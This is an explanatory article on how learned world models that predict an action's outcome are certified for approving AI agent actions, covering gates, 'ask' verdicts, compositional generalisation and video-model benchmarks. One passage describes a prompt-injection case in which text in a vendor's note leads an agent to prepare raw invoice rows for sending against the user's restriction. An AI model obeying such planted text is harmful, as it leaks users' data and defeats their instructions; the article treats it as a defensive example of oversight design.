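# Certifying the accuracy of learned world models used to approve agent actions

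## What does it mean to approve an action on a world model's prediction?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, such as clicking through a website, editing a spreadsheet, or steering a robot. Some actions are hard to undo. One safeguard is to predict what an action will do before the agent takes it, and allow it only if the predicted outcome is acceptable. The prediction comes from a world model, which is a model of how an environment changes after a given action. A world model is "learned" when its developers fit it to data rather than writing it by hand.

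If people or automatic checks are to approve actions based on such predictions, someone has to establish how accurate the predictions are, and for which actions. A certificate is a recorded claim about that accuracy, with its evidence, its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds. The hard cases are situations whose parts all appear in the training data, but never together.

### Learned world models, simulators and digital twins

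An agent seldom observes the whole state of its environment. It has a history $h_t$ of past observations and actions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, accordingly describe a world model in two parts. The model first turns the history into an estimate of the current state, $z_t = e(h_t)$. It then takes that estimate together with a candidate action $a_t$ and gives a probability distribution over what follows:

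$$p(z_{t+1}, c_t \mid z_t, a_t)$$

Here $z_{t+1}$ is the state after the action and $c_t$ is a safety cost. The survey's full version also covers the next observation, a reward, and events such as the end of the task or a broken constraint, though a given model may predict only some of these. The $a_t$ after the bar makes the prediction action-conditioned, so a different action from the same starting point yields a different forecast. $z_t$ is only an estimate of the true state. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

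A rollout is a prediction several steps long, made by feeding the model's predictions back into it. The horizon is the number of steps ahead, but definitions vary, so a claim of safety "at horizon 3" can mean different things. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), horizon 1 is the candidate action itself and horizon 3 is the action two records later. A prediction at horizon 3 covers only that later action, so it doesn't show whether something went wrong at horizon 2. A long horizon doesn't always involve a rollout, since some models predict the distant step directly, without intermediate predictions.

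A simulator is any executable mechanism that turns a state and an action into a next state. Engineers can build one by hand from physical equations or written rules, which lets people inspect its assumptions, such as the speed below which an equation holds. A learned world model can also serve as a simulator, but its validity depends on what its training data covered and how well it generalises beyond that data. Under the definition in the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a digital twin mimics a natural, engineered or social system, receives updates from its physical counterpart, has a predictive capability and informs decisions. A digital twin is typically specific to one asset, whereas a learned world model may apply regularities learned in one warehouse or website to another.

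A world model also differs from a policy, which maps a situation to an action. The world model maps a situation and an action to consequences. Some systems put both in one network, which makes it harder to tell whether a bad action came from a wrong forecast or a wrong choice.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

Approving an action on a world model's prediction takes four steps. The agent proposes an action, the system estimates the current state, the world model predicts the outcome, and a check compares the predicted outcome with a safety rule. The verdict is approve, refuse or ask. An approval given by a person is called a sign-off.

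An accurate prediction does not guarantee that the approved action is safe. Wang and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's location, the model predicts a clear path, the planner selects that path, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. The world model may have made no mistake, because a clear path is the correct prediction from a state that contains no obstacle. Even when the prediction is accurate, the safety rule may omit the harm that occurs, or the agent may execute a different action from the one someone reviewed.

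The verdict "ask" is easy to leave out of a design, but omitting it is a serious mistake. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for software agents that first checks whether it has a complete record of everything the proposed action depends on. It returns "unknown" if the record is incomplete, and "violation" or "allowed" otherwise. The monitor therefore treats missing evidence as neither safety nor a detected harm, though in the cautious setting the paper evaluates, the automatic gate blocks both violations and unknowns. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a simpler form of "ask", in which people set one standing rule for each category of consequence, and each rule either settles an agent's later requests or sends them back to the user.

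A system built on a learned world model also needs the "ask" option because the model may have no good basis for its forecast, even when the record of the present is complete. Most models will produce a forecast anyway.

### Advice, gate and evidence

Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways to use a world model's prediction, which give it different authority over an action. When the prediction serves as advice, the agent receives it and may keep or revise the action, but the prediction cannot block it. When the prediction serves as a gate, it determines whether the action runs. A blocked action returns to the agent for revision, and the gate checks the revised version before execution. If the prediction wrongly marks an action as safe, a gate lets the action run directly. With advice, the agent still applies its own judgment before acting, though how much this helps depends on the agent.

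The prediction can also serve as evidence for a person deciding whether to approve an action, as in an interface built by Hossain and colleagues. In their running example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Malicious text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send it. Nothing is wrong with the tool, the recipient or the file name. The interface quotes the user's original restriction, shows the exact pending transfer, and adds one statement connecting the two: the file contains rows from the raw invoices, and sending it would pass them to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that statement.

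Those statements rest on a log of what the agent has already done and involve no learned world model. This matters for certification because a reviewer can check a claim about the past against the log, but no log exists yet for a predicted outcome. For a learned prediction, a supervisor can consult the model's record on comparable cases, which is useful only if somebody has compiled it and defined "comparable".

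Developers also use world models to train agents on simulated experience. Nobody approves individual actions in that setting, but the trained agent can retain the model's biases.

### Two systems that preview software actions

Some software agents already predict the result of an action before executing it. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts how Microsoft Word, Excel and PowerPoint will respond to an action. The model takes the current screenshot and a candidate action and writes a short description of what will change. An image-editing model then redraws the screenshot to match. The agent proposes five actions, previews each and executes one. When the task is to put a password on an Excel workbook, for instance, the previews lead the agent to choose the "Protect Workbook" button.

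Guan and colleagues were motivated partly by safety, since editing or deleting content can be irreversible, but their test did not measure safety. On 339 recorded samples, they counted how often the agent's choice matched the recorded action in type, arguments, and judgment of whether the task was finished. Image previews raised the score of a GPT-4o agent from 0.456 to 0.472, a difference of five or six samples. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B gained more, from 0.390 to 0.419. In roughly 35% of samples, none of the five proposals matched the recording, so no preview could have helped. Showing text and image together gave lower scores than the image alone for all four agents, and lower scores than no world model for two of them.

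These are modest gains in choosing the next step of a task. Guan and colleagues did not count harmful actions, and no person approved any actions. They also drew their samples from successful runs, which presumably contain few destructive clicks, so we can infer little from the scores about how the model would depict one.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a precursor to this approach in *Web Agents with World Models*. Their motivating example is an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. Their model predicts, in plain text, how each candidate action will change a web page. To make the training data, they compared successive versions of a page, listed the elements that were added, changed or removed, and had a language model turn the list into a description. At run time, a separate value function scores each predicted page, and the agent takes the action with the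 highest score. The evaluation again measured task success, which the method raised from 12.8% to 16.6% for a GPT-4o agent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated websites.

When Chae and colleagues gave GPT-4o the true outcomes of ten candidate actions, its accuracy in picking the right one rose from 53% to 73%, so correct previews were useful. They also sorted 50 flawed predictions by type. Of these, 42% described things that should not be there, such as products the shop does not sell. Another 26% showed a misunderstanding of how part of the page works, and 24% were correct but too general. A lenient scorer would mark the general predictions right, but they would help a supervisor very little in deciding whether to approve an action.

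The language models in that study are long out of date, and the field now works at a larger scale. *SeerGuard* (2026), a paper on safety for phone agents, divides later interface models into those that predict in text and those that predict in pixels, and cites WebWorld, a web simulator trained on more than one million interactions. It also observes that researchers had so far used world models to improve task success, while safety methods had focused on detecting harmful instructions.

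### A warehouse, and the problem of new combinations

Consider an invented warehouse, in which every number is invented too. A software agent moves 20 kinds of item among 6 zones. Before each move a supervisor sees a predicted outcome. The prediction comes from a world model that the operator fitted to the log of past moves. Five handling rules fix what happens in the building:

- Chilled goods spoil after an hour outside the cold zone.
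- A heavy item crushes a fragile one beneath it.
- An oxidiser and a solvent in the same zone set off the fire alarm and close the zone.
- A move into the dispatch zone takes the item off the stock record.
- Goods under customs seal lose their clearance when they leave the bonded zone.

The items and zones are entities, or things whose state the world model tracks. A rule here is a regularity that determines what happens when entities interact. It may be physical (crushing), logical (the stock record) or institutional (customs clearance). The safety rule in the approval chain, by contrast, is the operator's choice of which outcomes to forbid, such as any move that damages goods, closes a zone or voids a clearance. A check against the safety rule is meaningful only if the world model gets the handling rules right.

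Now suppose the agent proposes to move peroxide, an oxidiser, into zone 4, where there is paint thinner. The log contains many moves of peroxide, paint thinner in zone 4 next to cardboard and tools, and the fire alarm going off when other chemicals were together in zone 2. But it has no case of peroxide and paint thinner together in zone 4. This is a novel combination, meaning a set of entities and rules that each appear in the training data but never appear there together.

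If the model predicts that the peroxide will arrive in zone 4 and nothing else will change, the supervisor will probably approve the action, and the zone will close. This is a missed risk, in which the model predicts that a harmful action will be harmless. It is also a decision-relevant error, because a correct prediction would have changed the supervisor's decision. If the zone had been empty and the model had only predicted the wrong shelf for the peroxide, the error would not have changed the decision.

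Such gaps in a log are hard to avoid. With 20 kinds of item, 6 zones and 5 rules, there are 20 × 6 × 5 = 600 combinations of one kind of item, one zone and one rule. If the zone holds two different kinds of item, there are 190 possible pairs and 190 × 6 × 5 = 5,700 combinations. Many of these are irrelevant (the spoilage rule doesn't apply to cardboard, for example), but an ordinary year of moves will still leave out a good number that matter.

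The compositional gap is the fall in prediction accuracy from combinations seen in training to novel combinations of the same parts. If the warehouse model is right on 97% of familiar combinations and 82% of novel ones, the gap is 15 percentage points. A test on moves picked at random from the same log would hardly show this gap, because nearly all of those moves would be familiar.

The "compositionality gap" has a similar name but is a different measure, used for language models. Among questions whose two steps a model can answer separately, it is the share on which the model gets the combination wrong. For example, a model may correctly name a book's author and give that author's birth year, but fail when asked for the birth year of the book's author. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) takes the term from earlier work by Press and colleagues and reports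 a gap of 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. The measure involves no action or predicted change in an environment, and it does not compare combinations inside the training data with those outside it, so a low figure is not evidence that the warehouse model will make accurate predictions about peroxide in zone 4.

### What a certificate has to state

Whoever certifies a world model for approvals has to state what the model predicted, under which conditions, and with what error. Wang and colleagues propose similar requirements for safety claims in general. Their template covers the operating assumptions and model version, what the claim is about, the metric and test cases, and how far the evidence extends towards real consequences. They mark a claim as incomplete if any of these is missing.

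"What was predicted" means the particular output and how far ahead the model predicted it. A model that forecasts the position of items one move ahead has not forecast whether the fire alarm will sound, and a good score on positions should not count as a score on the alarm.

The operating envelope is the stated set of conditions under which people may use a world model's predictions to approve actions. These conditions include the model's version, the entities and rules involved, and the combinations of them that the tests covered.

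The error measure should fit the model's use. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 proposed actions are harmful. A model that always predicts "no harm" is right 98% of the time, but its risk recall, the share of harmful actions it flags, is zero. The figure in a certificate may be a measured rate, a statistical bound or part of a formal proof, which is the goal of the Guaranteed Safe AI research programme.

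A short certificate for the warehouse might state that version 3 of the model predicts damage, zone closures and loss of clearance one move ahead. It would limit that claim to single moves within the combinations in last year's log, and report that in a test on 2,000 held-out moves of that kind, the model flagged 36 of the 40 harmful moves. The supervisor could give the certificate some weight for an ordinary move. It offers no support for the peroxide move, because peroxide beside paint thinner in zone 4 is outside the stated conditions, so the right verdict is to ask.

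## When can a model be expected to predict new combinations?

The invented warehouse has 20 kinds of item, 6 zones and 5 handling rules, which make 600 combinations of one item, one zone and one rule. Testers who cannot try all 600 might aim to try every pair instead. There are 250 pairs, made up of 120 of an item and a zone, 100 of an item and a rule, and 30 of a zone and a rule. Each test covers three pairs. For example, moving peroxide into zone 4 and checking what the model predicts about the fire alarm covers peroxide with zone 4, peroxide with the alarm rule, and zone 4 with the alarm rule.

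Covering every pair takes at least 120 tests, because there are 120 item-zone pairs and each test contains only one. It can be done in exactly 120 by numbering the items from 0 to 19, the zones from 0 to 5 and the rules from 0 to 4, then testing item $i$ in zone $j$ under rule $(i+j) \bmod 5$. Each item is then tested under all five rules across the six zones, and each zone under all five rules across the twenty items. This suite covers 100% of the pairs but only 120 of the 600 triples, or 20%. The other 480 matter if some failures require a particular combination of item, zone and rule.

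### Combinatorial testing in ordinary software

Software testers have long faced the same problem. One answer is combinatorial testing, which uses a covering array, a table of tests that includes every combination of values for any $t$ factors. When $t = 2$, this is called pairwise testing.

The method relies on the observation that most software failures involve only a few factors. In studies between 1999 and 2004, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer failures involved three or more. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2, which a test of all pairs could detect. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) reported that, for a web server, a single value caused roughly 40% of failures and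 two interacting values caused another 30%, while three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. Pairwise testing could therefore have missed about 30% of those failures.

If no failure involves more than $t$ factors, a test suite that covers all $t$-way combinations is in effect exhaustive. NIST has not seen a failure that involved more than six factors, and it considers four-way to six-way testing strong assurance, though not a guarantee of finding every defect. The suite stays manageable because each test covers many combinations at once. With $n$ factors of $v$ values each, its size grows in proportion to $v^t \log n$, so it can handle hundreds of factors but grows quickly with the number of values per factor. NIST advises keeping that number under about ten. The warehouse has only three factors, one with 20 values, so it gains much less from the method than a typical program would.

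The choice of factors matters as much as $t$. The 600 triples describe the item being moved but not what is already in the zone, so a tester could run all 600 and never put peroxide beside paint thinner. Including the second item as a factor adds 190 pairs of different items. Testing each pair once takes at least 190 tests, and testing each pair in every zone takes at least 1,140.

### Why the assumption may fail for a learned model

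The pattern in software plausibly arises because programmers write conditions one at a time, and few conditions mention more than two or three factors. A learned model has no such conditions. Its prediction for each combination depends on parameters fitted to all the training examples together, and nothing in training limits an error to two or three factors.

Testers of ordinary software can measure which lines of code a test suite has run. Such structural measures do not apply to many learned components, so NIST suggests that coverage of the input space may be the only way to judge whether the tests are adequate. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines this coverage as the share of valid $t$-way combinations that appear in a set. Testers must first divide any continuous factor into a finite number of values, so a warehouse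 test suite could fully cover "cold" and "warm" even though the model fails at temperatures near the boundary between them.

Some evidence suggests that few-factor tests can still be informative about learned models. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TestifAI*, studied image and text classifiers under combinations of disturbances such as blur, brightness and zoom. If the disturbances act independently, the accuracies multiply, so a classifier that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three single disturbances should be right 50.4% of the time under all three. Because disturbances often don't act independently, the researchers trained a second model on test results with one or two disturbances and used it to predict results with three or four. Across five tasks, the error in estimated aggregate robustness was below 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs of the classifier.

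This result is encouraging for average accuracy but is weak evidence about a single dangerous combination. Aggregate robustness is a mean over many tests, so a large error on one combination can have little effect on it. The disturbances also leave the right answer unchanged, as when a stop sign is blurred. Putting peroxide beside paint thinner changes the right answer, so a tester has to know the new answer to score the model's prediction.

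Covering every pair is also less useful for training than for testing. Suppose each outcome is a number, such as the cost of damage, and no interaction involves more than two of item, zone and rule. Determining all 600 outcomes then takes 220 independent numbers: one baseline, 28 for the single factors and 191 for the pairs. The suite of 120 tests gives only 120 equations, too few to solve for 220 unknowns. If the effects of the three factors simply added up, there would be only 29 unknowns, and the same suite would be more than enough. A model's ability to predict new combinations therefore depends on how the factors combine as well as on how much data there is.

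### When new combinations follow from old ones

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved conditions under which a model that fits the combinations in its training data must also be right about new ones. They assume that the true process has the form

$$f(z) = C\big(\varphi_1(z_1), \dots, \varphi_K(z_K)\big)$$

Here $z_k$ is the state of part $k$, $\varphi_k$ gives what that part contributes by itself, and the composition function $C$ combines the contributions. The running example is a picture of two sprites, which are small coloured shapes. Each $\varphi_k$ draws one sprite on its own canvas, and $C$ lays one canvas over the other.

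The theorem has three main conditions:

- The model uses the same composition function $C$ as the true process. It may learn the contributions $\varphi_k$, but its designers have to know how they combine.
- Every state of each part that will occur in use also occurs somewhere in training. The paper's term for this is compositional support.
- For every state of each part, the training examples together reveal its whole contribution, which the paper calls sufficient support. If the front sprite always covers the same corner of the back one, no amount of such data will show what is in that corner.

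There are also technical conditions, namely that the functions are smooth enough and that the true and learned contributions agree at one starting point.

The proof looks at what happens to the output when only part $k$ changes. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \varphi_k}\,\frac{\partial \varphi_k}{\partial z_k}$$

The left side comes from the data, and $C$ is known. Sufficient support means that, for a given state of part $k$, enough training examples share that state to solve for the last term. Solving for it in every state shows how the part's contribution varies, and the starting point fixes its absolute level. Once all the contributions are known, $C$ gives the outcome of any combination, including those that never occurred in training.

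Wiedemer and colleagues showed how much built-in structure matters by comparing a single large network with one that had the composition function built in. The training images contained two sprites and showed each in all its states, but only while the other stayed in one of a few base states. They scored reconstructions by $R^2$, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always producing the average image. On familiar combinations, the single network scored 0.948 and the structured one 0.957. Over the full range of combinations, the single network fell to −0.500, while the structured one scored 0.951. The single network was large enough for the task, since it scored 0.931 when trained on the full range.

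When the experimenters removed some positions of a sprite from training, the structured network failed at exactly those positions. It also did badly when the two sprites were so close together that one always hid parts of the other. Another variant broke the formal condition on sufficient support and still generalised well, so the conditions are enough for success but not always necessary.

The theorem has two serious limits for certification. It applies only if the model matches the true process perfectly on the training combinations, so it gives no error bound on new combinations for, say, a warehouse model that is 97% accurate on familiar ones. The designers also have to know $C$. A reviewer can read $C$ directly from a world model written as a program, but a large neural network may have no separate composition function.

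### A case where the conditions hold

Suppose the log shows that a pallet of chilled salmon left in zone 4 for two hours spoils, at a cost of €400. It also shows that a case of wine under customs seal loses its clearance when it enters zone 4, at a cost of €900. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the warehouse.) The salmon and the wine have never been in zone 4 together. The spoilage rule acts on the salmon alone and the customs rule on the wine alone, so the losses add:

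$$f(\text{salmon}, \text{wine}) = f(\text{salmon}, \text{none}) + f(\text{none}, \text{wine}) - f(\text{none}, \text{none})$$

This gives 400 + 900 − 0 = €1,300. Three familiar cases determine the new one. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem, but applied to a list of separate cases instead of smooth functions.

Each condition matters here. If the log contained only ten-minute stays, the salmon would be a familiar item in an unfamiliar state, and the model could not infer that it would spoil. If the log recorded only the larger loss from each move, the composition function would be a maximum. The model could then learn the loss from the salmon only from entries in which no other loss was larger, just as it could learn the back sprite only from pictures in which the front one did not cover it.

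### Features, objects and rules

Whether a combination counts as new under the theorem depends on what the designers treat as a part. For example, the training data may include heavy items and fragile items but no single item that is both. The theorem would cover such an item only if weight and fragility were separate parts with a known way of combining. In the sprite experiment, each part was a whole sprite, with its position, shape, size and colour, so the support condition required every combination of those properties to appear in training.

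The theorem works best for new combinations of objects, such as the salmon and the wine, provided that the objects do not affect each other. New combinations of rules are harder because they can change $C$ itself. For example, when goods under customs seal go straight from the bonded zone to dispatch, one rule removes them from the stock record and another cancels their clearance. If the customs software looks up goods in the stock record, the result depends on which update happens first, and a log in which the two rules only apply separately has no information about the order.

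In all of these cases the model also needs a representation of the parts. The sprite experiment gave the model the true state of each sprite, but a model that works from screenshots or camera images has to find the parts itself. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues extended the theory to that setting in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023). Their model has an encoder, which turns an image into a set of slots, one per object, and a decoder, which redraws the image from the slots. They proved that the slots will match the true objects on the training combinations if each pixel depends locally on at most one object and some further conditions on the objects and the training range hold. If the decoder draws each slot separately and adds up the results, it will also draw new combinations correctly.

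The encoder can still misread a new combination that the decoder would draw correctly. To prevent this, the method shuffles slots between training images, has the decoder draw the mixture, and trains the encoder to recover the shuffled slots from the result. In a test with an existing model called Slot Attention, reconstruction had an $R^2$ of 0.99 on familiar combinations and 0.71 on new ones. An additive decoder alone raised the score on new combinations only to 0.72. Adding the shuffled training and a fixed starting point for the slots raised it to 0.92. The encoder's job corresponds to estimating the current state in an approval system, so a new combination can cause an error before the model predicts anything.

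These guarantees hold only if the objects do not interact in the image, and the experiments excluded images in which one object covered another. *Interaction Asymmetry* (2024) gives later results on compositional generalisation and characterises functions whose interactions stop at a given order. Interactions matter most for an approval system because many harms consist of one thing acting on another.

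### Two worlds with the same log

The peroxide and the paint thinner have each been in zone 4 without the other, and nothing happened. The addition that worked for the salmon and the wine gives 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 for this pair, so a model built on it will predict no harm. Two worlds are possible. In world A the pair does not react, and in world B it sets off the alarm.

| In zone 4 after the move | World A | World B |
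|---|---|---|
| Neither | Zone stays open | Zone stays open |
| Peroxide only | Zone stays open | Zone stays open |
| Paint thinner only | Zone stays open | Zone stays open |
| Both | Zone stays open | Alarm, zone closes |

The log contains only cases from the first three rows, so it is equally probable in either world. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{log})}{P(A \mid \text{log})} = \frac{P(\text{log} \mid B)}{P(\text{log} \mid A)} \cdot \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)}$$

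The log does not change the odds between the two worlds. Any training method will produce the same model in both, because it receives the same data. If that model gives a probability $p$ that the zone will close, its error is $p$ in world A and $1-p$ in world B, so the larger error is at least one half. Using a bigger network or logging another ten years of moves that keep the two chemicals apart would not lower this bound.

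*Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) proves a general version of this argument. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give each variable's value from its causes and some random noise. In the relational version, one equation serves for all objects of a type, however many there are and however they are connected. If an arrangement of objects is missing from the data, then for any such model there is another that agrees with it on all the arrangements in the data and disagrees on the missing one.

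Their example is a car that brakes in response to traffic signals and pedestrians. In one model, the car brakes if any signal that controls it shows "walk". In the other, the signals combine by "exclusive or", so two "walk" signals cancel out. In both models, noise reverses the car's response 20% of the time. The models are identical as long as each car has at most one signal. When two signals both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the car brakes with probability 0.8 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

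Another theorem in the paper shows that passive observation may not determine what happens when somebody intervenes, even for an arrangement that is in the data. For example, if warehouse staff moved peroxide only on days when the ventilation was running, the log would make the move look safer than it would be for an agent that might do it on any day.

A model can predict new combinations under added assumptions, and Ejaz and Bareinboim specify which ones are enough. Someone must supply a causal graph that shows which attributes affect which. The outcome being predicted must not share unobserved causes with other variables, and the data must include a case whose causes cover the range needed for the new one. If the graph also specifies that braking depends only on whether at least one signal shows "walk", scenes with one signal are enough to predict scenes with two.

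The warehouse has a similar solution. The log includes alarms from other chemicals in zone 2. If the outcome depends only on whether an oxidiser and a solvent share a zone, and not on which chemicals or which zone, those alarms imply that world B is correct about the peroxide. The log alone does not justify that assumption, because it is equally consistent with only these chemicals reacting, and only in zone 2. The justification has to come from chemistry, and a certificate that relies on the assumption should include it explicitly.

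The same paper gives a procedure for testing whether the data and the graph together determine an answer. The procedure trains two models to fit the data, one making the predicted probability as low as possible and the other as high as possible. If their predictions agree, it returns the answer; otherwise it reports failure. In simulated traffic, the gap between the two predictions shrank almost to zero for a question that could be answered from the data and stayed wide for one that could not. In a separate test, models trained only on scenes with at most one signal per car predicted poorly for a car with two, and adding scenes from a second layout restored their accuracy.

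A wide gap would be a good reason for an approval system to return "ask", but a narrow gap is only as reliable as the graph. If the graph leaves out the possibility that chemicals react, both models will predict that the move is safe.

### What a test on held-out combinations supports

A developer can measure the compositional gap by removing some combinations from training and comparing the model's predictions for them with the known outcomes. If the developer chooses the combinations at random from a defined list, the result estimates the average error over that list.

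A model can have high average accuracy and still miss rare dangers. Suppose that 3 of the 190 item pairs react dangerously, and that a model predicts no reaction for any pair. A test on 20 randomly chosen pairs will include none of the dangerous ones about 71% of the time, and the model will then score 100%. Real logs make the problem worse, because staff keep chemicals apart when they know they react. The logged pairs are therefore safer than the rest, and a test that draws only on the log will underestimate the danger. Outcomes for pairs missing from the log have to come from another source, such as a laboratory or a trusted simulator.

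A high score also doesn't establish that the model has learned the rules. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, trained networks to move or rotate a coloured shape on a grid. Each task had two shapes, two colours and two actions, and four of the eight combinations were in training. One network scored 100% on the held-out combinations, including the one furthest from training, when shapes moved left or up, but it did not generalise meaningfully when they rotated by 90 or 180 degrees. Its designers had restricted it to copying whole rows and columns of the image, which suits shifts but not rotations. The perfect score was good evidence about shifts, but it came from the designers' knowledge of the task.

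Developers can learn more from such a test if they choose held-out cases that challenge a particular assumption. In the warehouse, they could remove several oxidiser–solvent pairs from training, including every alarm from one zone, and see whether the model still predicts the alarm. Success would support the claim that the model responds to the class of chemical and not to the pairs it has seen. They should also hold out harmless pairs, because a model that predicts an alarm for every new pair would pass the first part of the test.

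## How well do current world models predict new combinations?

To measure a compositional gap, a tester has to know which combinations the training data contained. Researchers who train their own small models know this, but those who test commercial video models usually have to guess which scenes resemble the training data. Several prominent results from 2026 concern commercial models, so they are better evidence about physical accuracy in general than about the compositional gap.

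### Video models trained on simple physics

Kang, Yue and colleagues built a simulated two-dimensional world in which objects move and collide to study video models (*How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, 2024). Fixed laws of mechanics determine every video, so each opening has exactly one correct continuation. They tested the models on situations like those in training, new combinations of familiar parts, and situations outside the range of the training data.

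The video models that Kang and colleagues tested generalised perfectly to situations like those in training. On new combinations, they improved measurably as the researchers scaled up the experiments. They failed outside the training range, and the researchers concluded that scaling alone would not lead video models to discover physical laws. The models were "case-based", copying the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Colour had the most influence on which example they copied, followed by size, velocity and shape.

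Copying may explain why scale helps with new combinations. As training covers more combinations, the closest example to a new one becomes more similar to it, so copying that example gives a smaller error. This helps little if the new combination is a dangerous exception. If the peroxide in the invented warehouse comes in blue drums, a model that copies might base its prediction on past moves of a harmless liquid in blue drums.

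Later work is more encouraging about one kind of motion. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained video models on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model generated the lamp's motion from a starting image and the motion of the ceiling. The training objective contained no physical equation. On 400 unseen cases, with new earthquakes, buildings, lengths or hanging objects, the best model, Wan2.2, had an average horizontal error of 18.7 mm, slightly less than one pixel.

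The researchers also changed the shaking halfway through some videos by halving it, switching it or stopping it. This resembles the predictions an approval system needs, because the history stays the same and only the intervention differs. Wan2.2 followed the change accurately in 60 of 63 cases. Four of the other models did so in 53 to 63 cases, and SANA-Video 2.0 in only 27.

Every training video showed a single object. When the test scenes contained two or three, each object in the predictions swung at its own pace, and for three of the models the lengths implied by the motion correlated with the true lengths at 0.92 to 0.96. Two networks trained from scratch on the same videos had about half of Wan2.2's error on ordinary validation cases, but they merged three objects into one. Choosing a model by its error on familiar scenes would therefore have meant picking one that failed on new combinations.

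The pretraining data presumably included many scenes with several objects, so the combination may not have been new to the models. The hanging objects also don't affect each other, which is the easy case in theory. Collisions were harder. When Li, Wang and colleagues extended the method to a block that rocks and hits the floor, the block lost only 31% as much angular speed at impact as it should have.

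Some failures came from the estimate of the current state rather than from the predicted motion. When HunyuanVideo-1.5 had only a single image of an object starting at rest at 60 degrees, it left the object hanging there motionless. It made the object swing when it was given two seconds of correct motion ending in the same position. An approval system that previews an action from one camera frame could fail in the same way.

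### Nearly identical scenes with opposite outcomes

A box a few millimetres inside its tipping point at the edge of a table stays where it is, and a box a few millimetres past it falls. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, made 300 pairs of images like this, covering 25 tasks. Each task has a margin $m(s)$, such as the distance of the box from its tipping point, and the outcome depends only on the sign of the margin:

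$$y(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(s) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two images in a pair look almost the same but lie on opposite sides of $m = 0$. A video model generates a video from each image separately, and two AI judges decide which outcome each video shows. A pair counts as correct only if both videos show the right outcome, so random guessing would score 25%.

Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 scored highest of the 11 models, at 18.3% overall. It solved 31.3% of the pairs in real-world settings, but no model solved more than 5.3% of the simulated pairs. Most of the 300 "real" images are edited photographs or staged synthetic stills, and only 59 come from footage with a recorded outcome.

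A model can score below chance by giving the same answer for both images in every pair, because it gets half the images right but solves no pairs. Where the judges could read both videos, the video models showed the same outcome for both images in 72% of real pairs and 89% of simulated pairs. Unclear videos and disagreements between the judges also counted as errors. For approvals, the identical answers are the dangerous errors, because a model that shows the box staying put in both cases misses the risk in one of them.

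A model could also pass by changing its answer after any small visual change. To check for this, Luo and colleagues used sets of four equally spaced positions in which only the middle step crosses the boundary. Their score is the share of middle steps on which the answer changed minus the share of outer steps on which it changed. All 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and no score differed reliably from zero. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a vision-language model that answers in text from the same images, changed its answer on 61% of middle steps and 15% of outer steps, for a score of +0.46.

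An agent built on Gemini 4 Argon, which wrote code to measure the image before answering, solved 93.3% of the real pairs, so the images contained the necessary information. The agent made three errors on 480 images spaced across the boundary. Putting the measurements through a physics engine changed 4 of 761 predictions. When the researchers stated the correct outcome in the prompt, the best video model's score rose from 18.3% to 73.7%. Most of the failures thus came from misreading the state of the scene, although the models also did not always draw the correct outcome when told what it was.

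These results favour predictors that measure a scene and answer in text over those that generate images of the future. But this advantage depends on the quantity that decides the outcome being visible. For example, measuring an image cannot show whether two unlabelled liquids will react.

Wan2.2 did well on the swinging lamps but scored only 14.0% on the Flip Test. Fine-tuning probably explains the difference, since none of the six models in the lamp study could produce a normal swing before it. Broader training on physical scenes seems to help much less. Cosmos3-Super, a large model built for physical applications, scored 13.7% on the Flip Test. A certificate for a fine-tuned video model should therefore name the kind of system the model was tuned on.

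Neither the Flip Test nor *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates seen from unseen cases, so their scores do not measure a compositional gap. The latter tests whether generated videos obey physical relationships, such as whether two pendulums of equal length but different weight swing with the same period. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100, and up to 15 of the 100 points are for visual consistency alone.

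### Familiar objects in unfamiliar uses

Familiar objects can also interact in rare ways. For example, a coin can turn a screw, and a heavy book can crack a walnut. *TailOR* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2026) contains 80 tool-use tasks, each with one usual tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that could not. Image and video models must either show what will happen or depict an outcome stated in the prompt. An AI judge scores the results against a checklist, so there is no simple chance level.

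Models performed worse with unusual tools than with usual ones, and worse still with impossible ones. The largest drops were in the correctness and physical realism of the interaction, not in picture quality. Even when the prompt stated the outcome, models often reverted to a familiar pattern. The impossible tools matter most for approvals, because if a model shows every attempted action succeeding, approvers get no warning of the ones that would fail.

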